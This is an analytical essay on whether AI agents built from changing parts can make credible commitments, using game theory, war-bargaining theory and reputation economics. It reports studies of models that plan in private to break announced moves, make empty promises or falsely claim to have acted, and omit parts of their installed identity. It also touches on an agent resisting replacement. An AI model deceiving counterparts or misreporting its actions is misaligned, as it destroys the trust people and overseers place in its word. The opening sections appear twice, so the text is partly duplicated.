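# Whether an AI system made of changing parts can make credible promises

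## Promises by an AI system made of changing parts

A credible commitment is a promise that its recipient has good reason to rely on, even though the promiser must give something up to keep it. Political scientists use the idea to explain why states fight wars when both sides would do better under a peaceful bargain. AI researchers have taken it up because AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, have begun to trade, negotiate and share work with people and each other.

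An AI agent may consist of several models or act on different goals in different settings, and its developer may retrain or replace it every few months. What governs its behaviour can therefore change between the day it makes a promise and the day the promise falls due, a complication that most of the older theory leaves out. A system whose behaviour results from several parts in any of these ways is a composite agent, and the party that must decide whether to rely on its promise is the counterpart. Can a composite agent make its counterpart any promise about the future that deserves to be believed?

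### What makes a promise credible

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) follows a theory of software agents in which a commitment has a debtor and a creditor. Once some condition holds, the debtor owes the creditor an action within a window of time, unless something releases the debtor. This definition assumes a single debtor from start to finish, which is in doubt when the agent is composite.

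*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action in a way that makes backing out impossible or costly. The commitment is credible when other actors believe that the promiser will follow through. Belief alone is a weak test, since a careless counterpart may believe a promise without good reason. Someone about to spend money because of a promise needs grounds for believing it.

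AI systems could make some promises more credibly than people can. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI system could credibly commit to erasing private information that someone reveals to it, whereas a person cannot forget at will. They also warn that an agent able to make credible promises can probably make credible threats.

*Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, by Anni Leskelä, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself, or its genuine intentions. A commitment mechanism is narrower, a particular way for an agent to limit its own options where others can see it. In the standard example, two drivers race towards each other in a game of chicken, and one visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window.

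On this definition, an agent can have perfect commitment ability and still break its word, for example if it fully intends to deliver, shows the counterpart everything about itself, and is then retrained. Leskelä acknowledges that an agent's model of itself may not match what it later does, but hopes the error will be too small to affect the bargaining. I see no reason to expect a small error for a composite agent, because an accurate self-description covers only the parts that currently control its behavior.

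## Promises by an AI system made of changing parts

A credible commitment is a promise that its recipient has good reason to rely on, even though keeping it requires the promiser to give something up. Political scientists use the idea to explain why states fight wars when both sides would do better under a peaceful bargain. AI researchers now use it because AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, have begun to trade, negotiate and share work with people and each other.

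An AI agent may consist of several models, pursue different goals in different settings, or be retrained or replaced by its developer every few months. What governs its behaviour when a promise falls due can therefore differ from what governed it when it made the promise, a complication that most of the older theory leaves out. A system whose behaviour results from several parts in any of these ways is called a composite agent here, and the party deciding whether to rely on its promise is called the counterpart. The question is whether a composite agent can make promises about the future that its counterpart should believe.

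### What makes a promise credible

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) follows a theory of software agents in which a commitment has a debtor and a creditor. The debtor owes the creditor an action once some condition holds, within a window of time, unless something releases the debtor. This definition assumes a single debtor from start to finish, and a composite agent may not meet that assumption.

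Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or brings a penalty. A commitment is credible when other actors believe that the promiser will follow through. Belief alone is a weak test, because a careless counterpart may believe a promise without good reason. Someone about to spend money on the strength of a promise needs grounds for believing it.

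AI systems could make some promises more credibly than people can. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI system could credibly commit to erasing private information, whereas a person cannot reliably forget at will. They also warn that an AI system able to make credible promises may be able to make credible threats too.

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Anni Leskelä defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself, or its genuine intentions. A commitment mechanism is narrower. It is a way for an agent to restrict its own options where others can see it. The usual example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window.

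Under this definition, an agent can have perfect commitment ability and still break a promise. For example, it may fully intend to deliver and show the counterpart everything about itself, but its developer may then retrain it. Leskelä acknowledges that an agent's model of itself may not match what it ends up doing, but hopes the error will be too small to affect bargaining much. The error could be large for a composite agent, because even an accurate self-description may cover only the parts currently in charge.

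### The commitment problem

The theory starts from a puzzle about war. War is destructive, so two states that can foresee roughly how a war would go could settle on similar terms and avoid the destruction. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational leaders from settling. One reason is that each side has private knowledge of its strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain good for both sides fails because at least one of them would have an incentive to break its promise when the time came to keep it.

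In Fearon's simplest case, each of two gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers mutual peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce the peace, neither can credibly promise it. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation, but they do not help here because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly may be killed before the next round.

His account of preventive war adds time and is more relevant here. In an invented example, two states share a prize that yields 1 in every period and discount each future period by a factor of 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. The rising state would win a war with probability 0.3 today and 0.7 from the next period on. The winner takes the whole prize, and war reduces each side's payoff by 1.

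If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, it gets at most today's whole prize, worth 1. From tomorrow the rising state can demand 0.8 of the prize in every period, the most the declining state will accept. The remaining 0.2 per period is worth only 1.8 today. Waiting therefore brings at most 2.8, so the declining state attacks. Both sides would do better with a permanent split of 0.65 to 0.35 in the declining state's favour, which would give them 6.5 and 3.5, compared with 6 and 2 from war. That bargain fails because the rising state would break it as soon as it could get 0.8.

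Fearon finds the same logic in 1914. Russian leaders might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans to prevent a German and Austrian attack, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push harder there, whatever its leaders had intended. He claims only that this made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that preventive war, first-strike advantages and disputes over strategic territory share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Let R₁ and R₂ be what the rising side can secure by fighting now and in the next period, D₁ what the declining side can secure by fighting now, V the total value at stake and δ the discount factor. Bargaining breaks down when

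δR₂ − R₁ > V − (R₁ + D₁).

The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side measures the surplus that peace would save. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 and the surplus is 10 − 8 = 2. Because the shift exceeds the surplus, the most that the rising side can credibly promise is too little to persuade its rival not to fight.

Hammond and colleagues cite both papers when they warn that pressure to defect in high-stakes situations could make it harder for AI agents to trust each other. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, likewise lists power shifts among the factors that could make AI agents fight instead of negotiate. But Fearon's states are single actors whose motives never change, and they renege because their opportunities have changed. A composite agent may renege even when its opportunities haven't changed, because a different part of it now decides.

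Powell comes closer to this case with a state that contains two factions. Suppose the state would win a war with probability 0.6, and war destroys a tenth of the prize. If the state acted as one, it should accept any share above 0.54, and its rival would concede up to 0.64. Now suppose the ruling faction gets 80% of whatever the state holds while in office and 20% once out of it, and its chance of staying in office is 0.9 after a victory but 0.4 after a settlement. The faction will then refuse any share below about 0.91, which is more than the rival would concede, so the two states fight. They fight because the other faction within the state cannot bind itself to share the gains of peace if it takes over. A foreign state that studied only its rival's national interest would not predict the war.

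### Three kinds of composition

A composite agent's governing coalition is the set of parts whose agreement or combined weight decides what the agent does. It can change through turnover, when one part, leader or version replaces another, or through realignment, when different parts or interests come to govern, even if nothing has been replaced. What counts as a governing coalition, turnover or realignment depends on how the agent is put together.

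Some agents are made of modules that act together, such as a planning model, a model that checks spending and a model that screens for legal trouble. A voting rule or a controlling program turns their outputs into one action, and the governing coalition is whichever modules prevail under it. In such an agent, turnover means swapping a module, while realignment can come from a change in the weights or from two modules starting to agree where they used to differ. Leskelä doubts that a counterpart could check such an agent piece by piece, because in a complex world the parts of an effective reasoner are unlikely to be separable enough to rule out a seemingly trustworthy module serving a hidden defection.

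Other agents have only one network, which acts on different goals depending on the prompt, the task or the stakes. Their goals can therefore change while the weights stay fixed. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models announce their moves in repeated games and then act. They found that the same model could always do what it announced in one game and almost never do so in another. A counterpart who had dealt with the model in one game would have learned little about whether it would keep its word in another.

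The change of context may also be invisible from outside. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), a study of agents that keep running across many sessions, describes agents that seemed to resume a conversation appropriately but, when questioned, identified themselves as the underlying model and not as the persona their operators had deployed. Such behaviour may depend on state in the surrounding software that the transcript does not show. The study covers one model family on one deployment stack, and an agent that gives a different name may still act the same way. Still, a smooth conversation is poor evidence that whatever governed the agent's behaviour before continues to do so.

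In the third kind of composition, the parts are successive versions of the system. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, treat the lasting agent as a bundle of identity, memory and code, and the language model as a replaceable component that runs it. They moved a working agent to another host, from a Codex runtime to a Claude runtime, and to another chat service, and its identity record, memory, code revision and task numbers all survived. Most of what they preserved is external state, meaning the instructions, memory and rules that are stored outside a model's weights and that software loads into whichever model is in use.

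The current model and its external state together govern such an agent. Replacing the model is turnover, and editing the instructions can cause a realignment even if the model stays the same. Zhao and Zhao say their results do not establish equivalent behaviour after a move. A good record does not guarantee equivalent behaviour either. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) notes that a system may recall the order of its values and still choose an action that conflicts with it.

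Copying creates a problem for AI agents that states do not have. If someone copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies carry the same identifier and the same list of debts. Zhao and Zhao's protocol allows only one cooperating copy at a time to act with authority, but it cannot by itself stop a malicious copy that holds its own working credentials.

Real systems can combine all three kinds. An agent may have several modules, each sensitive to context and updated on its own schedule.

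### Four ways a promise fails

Someone who receives nothing on the due date knows that the promise failed but not why. The reason matters because a remedy for one kind of failure may not work for another.

Sometimes an agent promises something it could never have done. For example, a chatbot without a scheduler says it will remind the user tomorrow, but it will not run again until the user writes. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment, and they tested for it with 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar later actions. With no tools and no information about their own runtime, four small open-weight models made empty promises or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9% of responses. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4%, mainly because it declined or asked questions instead. Anyone who knows the agent's configuration can detect this fault when the agent makes the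 promise, and later changes to the agent do not cause it.

When a chatbot says a colleague will call back but has no means of delegating the job, the promise is empty because one agent cannot directly commit another. If the next model version counts as another agent, every promise that outlasts an update looks empty for the same reason. Zhao and Zhao would answer that the promise binds the lasting bundle rather than the model. That settles who is bound, but it doesn't assure the counterpart that the promise will be kept.

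In other cases the agent could keep its promise but would have broken it even if it had not changed. Shi and colleagues recorded each model's private plan before its public announcement. When a model departed from its announcement, its plan usually already included the departure, and did so in over 90% of cases where deception was most common. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) examines one-shot games in which models can depart from announcements without penalty. The experimenters chose the announcements in these games, and the models decided whether to honour them. A new version that inherits its predecessor's promises is in a similar position.

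The remaining two failures are the main subject here because only they arise from changes in the agent's parts. In the first, the record is intact, but the agent is no longer disposed to keep the promise because the parts now in control give it a different weight. In the second, the promise is missing from the agent's memory. In Zhao and Zhao's design, a transcript does not automatically become memory, and a commitment enters the lasting record only if an explicit policy puts it there. A new model could therefore have no record of a debt that it would otherwise honour.

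A developer who has kept the old version can often tell why an updated system broke a promise. If the old version also breaks the promise in the same situation, the update did not cause the failure. If only the new version breaks it, the developer can show that version the promise. If it then keeps the promise, that suggests the update lost knowledge of it, while a refusal suggests the update changed the system's priorities. The comparison needs repeated runs, because agents also forget without any update. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested agents in a simulated week in which they had to remember deferred tasks while busy with something else. The best agent's F1 score, which penalises both missed tasks and false alarms, was only 65.1%.

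### Agent A and counterpart B

In the example used from here on, agent A has three modules with voting weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. It decides by weighted majority, so any two modules can make a decision and none can do so alone. A promises counterpart B a later benefit worth 10 if B spends 4 now adapting its systems to A's. B cannot recover the 4. It ends up 6 ahead if A delivers, 4 behind if A does not, and at zero if it declines the offer.

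Assume that A can deliver and that its present modules intend to. Before the due date, A's developer may replace a module, change the weights or clear the memory that holds the promise. The modules that decide whether to deliver may then differ from those that voted for the promise. The promise horizon is the gap between promise and performance, measured either in the number of such updates or in time. How likely must delivery be before B should spend the 4, and how long can the horizon grow before B should refuse?

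## How expected turnover weakens a promise

If A delivers with probability p, B's expected gain is 10p − 4, so spending the 4 makes sense only when p is above 0.4, the amount B spends divided by the amount it receives if A delivers. Estimating p is harder than this calculation when A's developer will update the agent several times before the due date.

### A single promise

Let h be the probability that an update changes A's governing coalition, and r the probability that a new coalition reneges. An update then breaks the promise with probability hr and leaves it intact with probability 1 − hr. If the updates are independent of each other, the promise survives n of them with probability

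(1 − hr)ⁿ.

With h = 0.3 and r = 0.5, each update has a 15% chance of breaking the promise. The promise survives four updates with probability 0.52, so B can expect to gain about 1.2 and should accept. It survives six with probability 0.38, so B can expect to lose about 0.2 and should refuse. B should accept a horizon of at most five updates, which the promise survives with probability 0.44. Five updates take five months if the developer updates A monthly and fifteen if it updates A quarterly. Only the product of h and r matters, so an agent whose coalition changes half as often but whose new coalitions always renege is just as risky.

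The calculation assumes that an unchanged coalition always keeps its promises. This is optimistic, since Shi and colleagues found models that were already planning to depart from their announcements when they made them. If the original coalition would keep its promise only nine times in ten, the figure for five updates drops to just under 0.40, and B should accept at most four updates.

The formula also treats reneging as final, so no later coalition can revive a promise that a hostile one has cancelled. This fits a promise backed by a reserve of money that any coalition could spend, or by a record that any coalition could delete. But if a promise needs action only on the due date, only the last coalition's attitude matters, and the probability of delivery is instead 1 − r + r(1 − h)ⁿ. With the same numbers, this is 0.56 after six updates and never falls below 0.5, so B should accept at any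 horizon. A counterpart therefore needs to know whether a hostile coalition could do lasting damage before the due date.

Under A's voting rule, the risk of a broken promise varies from one update to the next. Suppose all three modules favour delivery at first, each update replaces one of them at random, and a new module opposes delivery half the time. The first update cannot break the promise, because the two remaining modules can outvote the new one. From the second update on, two of the three modules may oppose delivery, and the risk per update rises from 0.17 to about 0.21. The table gives the probability of delivery under each set of assumptions.

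| Updates before the due date | Any new coalition can cancel for good | Only the last coalition decides | Each update replaces one module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Real updates are unlikely to be independent. Suppose B cannot tell whether A's developer is careful, with a 0.05 risk of breaking the promise at each update, or careless, with a risk of 0.25, and thinks both equally likely. The average risk is still 0.15, but the promise now has a 0.46 probability of surviving six updates, so B should accept. The probability is higher because a careless developer tends to break the promise early, and later updates can't break it again, while a careful developer tends to keep it. Once the promise has survived four updates, B can raise the probability that the developer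 is careful from 0.5 to 0.72, which lowers the risk from the next update to about 0.11.

A regular schedule has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer rebuilds A completely once in every six updates, and a rebuild always breaks old promises. The average risk is one in six per update, so the formula would give a promise a 0.33 probability of surviving six updates, when the true probability is zero.

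B's risk also depends on whether failures are correlated across agents. Ten independent promises that each have a 0.52 chance of delivery would almost never all fail. If the ten agents share a base model and the same updates determine whether all ten promises are kept, they all fail with probability 0.48, in which case B loses 40.

### A continuing relationship

So far A has had nothing to lose by breaking its promise. If A and B expect to deal with each other again, B can threaten to stop cooperating if A breaks it. The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides choose in every round whether to cooperate or cheat. Here each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

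Suppose B cooperates until A cheats and never cooperates again after that, a strategy called the grim trigger. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, use it as their baseline because no harsher penalty exists within the game. If A discounts each later round by a factor δ, lasting cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) to it. Cheating brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round. A therefore cooperates if

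3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. In general the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from cheating a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation and P the payoff when both cheat.

Suppose A's leader loses office with probability q each round, whatever it does, and cares only about the rounds it spends in office. Next round's payoff counts only if the leader is still there, so its effective discount factor is δ(1 − q). Take δ = 0.9. With no turnover, a constant stream of payoffs is worth ten times one round's payoff. With q = 0.3, the effective factor is 0.63 and the stream is worth only 2.7 times one round's payoff, but the leader still cooperates. With q = 0.5, the factor is 0.45, which is below the threshold, and the leader cheats. Cooperation fails once q exceeds about 0.44. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) similarly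 uses the chance that a member leaves an online community in place of a discount factor.

A shorter horizon also makes the relationship more vulnerable to unusual temptations. McGillivray and Smith discuss such temptations for the case without turnover. If cheating would bring 10 instead of 5 in one particular round, cooperation in that round requires a discount factor of at least 0.78. A leader with a factor of 0.9 who is sure of staying would still cooperate, but one with the same factor and a 30% chance of leaving each round would cheat, even after a long record of honest dealing.

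How far this applies to AI depends on who makes the decisions and who collects the payoffs. A version trained to maximise results during its own service would behave like a leader who ignores what happens afterwards. But a developer that earns money from every version of A has a stake in all ten rounds, so it has reason to prevent the current version from cheating, provided that B's response would also hurt the developer.

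### Punishing the leader and sparing the country

Turnover weakens cooperation in this calculation because a leader who behaves well may still lose office, but it can strengthen cooperation if leaders lose office because they cheat. This is the idea behind leader-specific punishment, in which a state refuses to cooperate with the leader who cheated and starts afresh with the successor.

McGillivray and Smith begin with cases in which governments appeared to act this way. In March 1999, Bill Clinton said the United States had no quarrel with the people of Yugoslavia, only with its leadership. The Gulf states had cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein would not enforce sanctions on Iraq. When Hussein died in February 1999, they quickly offered the new regime money and trade, although policy had changed little under his son. In *Punishing the Prince* (2008), McGillivray and Smith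 extended the argument into a general theory of relations between states.

In the 2000 model, two leaders play the prisoner's dilemma. After each round, each country's citizens may replace their leader at a cost K. Each leader cooperates unless one of the two current leaders has cheated before. A new leader starts with a clean record.

Once their leader has cheated, the citizens can keep the leader and receive 1 in every later round, or give up K to remove the leader and receive 3 in every later round. Removal is worthwhile if K ≤ (R − P)δ/(1 − δ), which is 18 with the payoffs above and δ = 0.9. The citizens remove the leader to restore cooperation, whether or not they disapprove of the cheating, and they may even have profited from it. McGillivray and Smith regard this as an advance on earlier theories, in which voters punished leaders for broken agreements without any clear motive.

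A leader who expects removal compares the one-time gain from cheating with the loss of office. If office is worth W per round, and former leaders still share in the country's gains, the leader cooperates when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + W).

With W = 10, the threshold is 0.17, compared with 0.5 under the grim trigger. The threshold is lower only if W is greater than R − P, which is 2 here, and citizens on both sides can remove their leaders without too much difficulty. If either leader is safe in office, the threshold returns to 0.5.

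If even an honest leader randomly loses office with probability q each round, δ(1 − q) replaces δ in this condition. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the effective factor is 0.45, which is comfortably above the threshold. A leader with only an even chance of surviving each round may therefore still cooperate, because cheating would remove that chance. Frequent turnover still weakens the incentive to cooperate, because the leader has less future time in office to lose.

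In *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (McGillivray and Smith, 2005), countries can cooperate to varying degrees. Each country sets a level of trade protection between 0 and 100. The other country observes that level with some error and stops cooperating when the observed figure passes a threshold. An agreement is deeper if it holds protection closer to zero and more reliable if it breaks down less often. McGillivray and Smith find that leaders who are easy to replace can commit to deeper and more reliable agreements, because they would lose their jobs if caught cheating. Where leaders are hard to remove, agreements are shallow and a breach leads to a long period without cooperation. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (McGillivray and Smith, 2004) tests the theory on trade data.

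The punishment has to be public to work. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Smith argues that citizens have less reason to depose a leader if they do not know that doing so would end the punishment. B would likewise have to announce in advance which change at A would lead B to cooperate again.

### The developer in the citizens' place

For an AI agent, the equivalent of the citizens is whoever loses when B withdraws and can replace the version responsible. This is usually the developer, or a company that deploys the agent and can switch to another model. A's users may also suffer from the withdrawal, but they cannot install a new version.

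Replacing a version can be very easy. If McGillivray and Smith's theory carried over unchanged, this would make a developer more credible, because B could count on it to retire a version that cheated. But they assume that the leader alone chooses policy and that the citizens only judge the result. A developer, by contrast, trains the version, writes its instructions and often keeps the proceeds of its cheating.

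Suppose the developer has a version cheat once and then replaces it, and B resumes cooperation with the successor. The developer gets 5 − K in that round, where K is deducted for the replacement, instead of 3. It loses nothing later, so it gains whenever K is below 2. If K is between 2 and 18, the developer would not profit from doing this but would still remove a version that had cheated on its own initiative. Above 18, it would keep that version. So if B cooperates with every new version, B is worse off when K is below 2 than when it is between 2 and 18. At K = 0.5, the developer could cheat and replace the version every round, collecting 4.5 each time while B got nothing.

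McGillivray and Smith notice the same temptation among voters, who might like a leader to cheat on their behalf and then leave. They argue that such collusion fails because voters could not be trusted to compensate the leader afterwards, and because other countries would refuse to cooperate if they saw it coming. The lack of compensation protects B only if the version acts to stay in service. If nothing in its training gives it that tendency, W is zero, and no discount factor below 1 satisfies the condition for cooperation. Training the tendency into it would be a dubious remedy, because the same tendency could lead it to resist legitimate replacement. Without it, B's only protection is its own refusal to forgive automatically.

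One response is to make it expensive to start again with a clean record. In *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, Cabral (2005) analyses a seller who can save effort worth e by supplying a bad product and then return under a new name. If new names are free, buyers should expect this and refuse to pay. Trust becomes possible when the cost of establishing a new name, such as advertising or a period of low prices, exceeds e/δ, where δ is the seller's discount factor.

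Let F be what the developer loses in the first round with each new version because B treats it less generously. By the same reasoning, the developer gains nothing by cheating and then swapping versions if K + δF is at least 2. With K = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, F must be at least 1.67. But B should also hold K + δF below 18, or the developer will prefer to keep a version that has cheated.

Honest developers would have to pay F as well. Friedman and Resnick studied this problem in a population whose members meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. If names are permanent, members can sustain almost complete cooperation by punishing known cheats. When members can change their names freely, cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established members at first. They proved that no arrangement does substantially better than this in a large population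 with occasional mistakes. When a tenth of the members leave in each period, the average payoff is at most about 0.95 of the full cooperative payoff.

That loss is small because each member normally pays once in a long life. A developer that updates its agent before every deal would pay each time, and an F of 1.67 would take more than half of the 3 it earns from an honest round. Charging for every new version is therefore a poor defence against a developer that updates constantly, though a reasonable one if updates are rare.

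A fee for each new name also causes problems when some members are much richer than others. Friedman and Resnick show that a fee high enough to deter the rich may then exclude the poor. Likewise, a fee that would deter a large AI developer could shut out a small one. Friedman and Resnick suggest having an intermediary issue each person only one identifier in a given community. The intermediary can use cryptography to certify an identifier without learning which member holds it. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the developer or owner, since anyone can create more agents.

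*Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes the danger that, in markets where agents trade under identities anyone can create without permission, whoever controls an agent can abandon it after misconduct and easily start another. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposed reputation system for agents that do software work, leaves open how to treat newcomers.

### A version's record and a name's record

B could instead hold the next version responsible for what the last one did. Whether that is sensible depends on what the two versions have in common. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth) argues that a reputation should attach most to whoever has most influence over the decision. A country's behaviour under a dominant leader is then a poor guide to how it will behave under the successor. Its record is more informative if institutions constrain the leader.

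Two survey experiments tested how much a country's reputation for resolve depends on its leader, one using two unnamed countries and the other a detailed conflict between the United States and Iran. Respondents read that a country had stood firm or backed down in an earlier crisis, under either the present leader or a previous one, and judged whether it would stand firm now. Behaviour under a previous leader had a large effect on their answers. Having the same leader in both crises added an effect about half as big, and more when the leader was more influential. The experiments did not directly test promises or software, but their logic suggests that B should look at the current version's record if A's conduct depends mainly on that model's weights, and at the record of all versions under A's name if it depends mainly on lasting instructions and the developer's policy.

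Renshon and colleagues add that a country's reputation should count for more if its successive leaders resemble each other. This may hold for A when each version is trained on similar data with the same methods, but it would hold less well after a switch to another company's model. B may also be unable to tell which part of A was responsible for a breach. McGillivray and Smith left open whether the punishable agent in a state is the leader, a cabinet, a party or the whole bureaucracy. B faces the same difficulty if two of A's three modules voted to renege and B sees only the result.

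A name can predict behaviour, and it can also give a short-lived decision-maker a reason to behave well. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, modelled sellers who each stay for one period. A seller buys an established name at price p, trades under it and sells it to the next seller. Honouring a customer's trust earns 1 and lets the seller resell the name for p, while abusing it earns 2 but makes the name worthless. Honouring trust is therefore more profitable if p is greater than 1. The resale price gives each seller a stake in the name's future value, even though they stay for only one period.

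The name's price depends on what everyone expects. If buyers believe that sellers will abuse the name, nobody will pay for it, and sellers then have no reason to be honest. A longer record of honest dealing also doesn't make the name more valuable in this model.

Several economists have argued that an organisation can be more trustworthy than its temporary members. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) showed that people with finite careers cooperate more if their careers overlap within an organisation that continues indefinitely. A's modules overlap in a similar way when the developer replaces them one at a time, but not when it replaces all three at once. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001), owners close to retirement have as much incentive to work hard as young ones, because they can sell the firm's name when they leave.

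The developer owns an AI system's name throughout, so an outgoing version normally doesn't sell the name and receives nothing for leaving its successor a good one. The mechanism can therefore work only through the developer, which has reason to make each new version honour old promises as long as the name is worth more than the developer would save by breaking them. A developer that is about to close, or plans to launch a new product under a different name, no longer has that reason.

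Even a valuable name does not guarantee a good successor. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) found that when customers cannot see a firm change hands, there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. A developer could likewise put a cheaper and less reliable model behind a name that a better one had earned. However, *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) found that customers may continue to trust a name even after watching it change owners. A could therefore keep its reputation after an openly announced update.

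Easy renaming also affects people who have done nothing wrong. In an example built on Cabral's model, half of all sellers are good and satisfy buyers 90% of the time, and the other half satisfy them 50% of the time. If every seller who fails takes a new name, only 42% of the sellers with new names are good. Buyers should therefore trust a seller with a new name less than the average seller, even though many sellers with new names are genuine newcomers. The developer of an honest new agent would face the same suspicion if others routinely relaunched agents that had cheated.

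Expected change can occasionally improve behaviour. Cabral describes sellers who work hard only to show that they are not incompetent. Once a success proves this, they have no reason to keep trying. If buyers think a seller's competence may change from one period to the next, past success is weaker evidence, so the seller has to keep demonstrating competence. By analogy, B's doubts about each update could give A's developer a reason to keep proving A's reliability. This works only if B sees the results and can act on them before the large promise falls due.

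Holding a name responsible also requires its current bearer to know what earlier versions promised. In *Organizations and overlapping generations games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2004), new members of an organisation have no memory of earlier events and depend on what their predecessors tell them, which may be untrue. A's external state can give a new version a fuller record, but the outgoing version could leave its own breaches or debts out of that record, so B should keep a copy. A new version that keeps the name also may not keep the rest of the identity. *Identity Is More Than Recall* reports tests across several models in which agents selectively omitted parts of the identity installed in them.

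If several agents trade under one name, the behaviour of each affects the others. *Sustaining Group Reputation* describes a laboratory trust game in which players knew their partner's group but not who the partner was. When players shared information about past dealings, a group's earlier behaviour influenced later exchanges. A shared name would give A's developer a reason to control all copies of A, but one bad copy could then damage the reputation of the rest.

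A valuable name lowers r in the survival formula. The coalition may change just as often, but its successor is less likely to renege because the developer would lose future business by doing so. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while h stays at 0.3, the risk per update falls to 0.075 and the longest promise B should accept increases from five updates to eleven.

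## What changes of leader and coalition have done to states' commitments

The survival formula depends on how often the governing coalition changes (h) and how often a new coalition reneges (r). Both numbers are hard to obtain for AI agents, but political scientists have estimated similar quantities for states. Much of their evidence comes from military alliances, which are written promises that have known dates and often outlast the leaders who signed them.

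### How often alliances fail

Brett Ashley Leeds, a political scientist at Rice University, found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) that states broke roughly a quarter of their alliance commitments when war came and keeping them was hardest. That figure doesn't cover the many alliances that never face a war, or those that governments abandon in peacetime.

*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) followed 304 two-member alliances signed between 1816 and 1989. Of these, 105 (34%) ended because a member broke a major provision or renounced the treaty before its scheduled end. Another 75 ended when both members agreed to replace the main obligations with different ones, 47 ran their full term, and 33 ended when a member lost its independence. The remaining 44 were still in force in 2001 or had continued under a new treaty with the same main obligations.

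The alliances that ended had lasted 9.3 years on average, so the rate of violation was at most a little over 4% a year. An alliance's length is a poor guide to its reliability, since the ones that ended on schedule were the shortest on average.

Leeds and Savun then looked at what changed before alliances ended early, through either violation or renegotiation. If either member's political institutions had moved at least two points on a standard scale of democracy and autocracy since the signing, the risk of an early end at any given time was 53% higher. If either member's share of world military power had changed by more than a tenth, the risk was 88% higher. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but shifts in power, from which Fearon's and Powell's theories start, seem to matter at least as much as changes inside the state.

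Political institutions, the rules for choosing leaders and making policy, can stay the same while the people and interests in charge change completely. Even after a complete change of regime, the new government may either keep or renounce old promises. In 1917 the new Soviet government renounced all of Russia's alliances. In 1991 the Russian government promised to honour all of the Soviet Union's international agreements.

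### A new leader or a new coalition

Michaela Mattes, Leeds and Naoko Matsumura built a data set that separates changes of leader from changes in the interests a leader represents, so that researchers can find out which matters more. The data set, called Change in Source of Leader Support (CHISOLS), covers 2,412 leaders of 169 countries from 1919 to 2008, according to Rice University's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016).

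For each new leader, the coders asked whether the same groups in society kept the leader in power as had supported the predecessor. In democracies they generally judged this by party. When Gordon Brown succeeded Tony Blair as British prime minister in 2007, Labour still governed alone, so they recorded a new leader but no new coalition. When the Conservative David Cameron replaced Brown in 2010, they recorded both. In autocracies they looked for a new ruling clique or regime, so a handover within one royal family or military junta did not count as a new coalition. *Number of SOLS changes in the year*, a codebook entry from the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, limits the yearly count to new coalitions that held power for more than 30 days in a row.

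Every leader change in the data is a turnover in the terms used here, and the roughly half that brought in a new coalition are also realignments. A coalition counts as new if it differs from the previous leader's, so the definition does not cover a leader who switches to a different set of supporters while in office.

The coders identified a new coalition from party membership or regime, without looking at whether the country then changed its foreign policy. If they had inferred new coalitions from broken treaties, the finding that new coalitions break treaties would have been circular.

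Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, applied the distinction between a new leader and a new supporting coalition to two-member alliances between 1919 and 2001. In nondemocracies, a new supporting coalition was associated with decisions to abandon alliances before their scheduled end. In democracies, a new coalition did not affect the chance that an alliance would end early. They also found no effect from a change of leader in itself.

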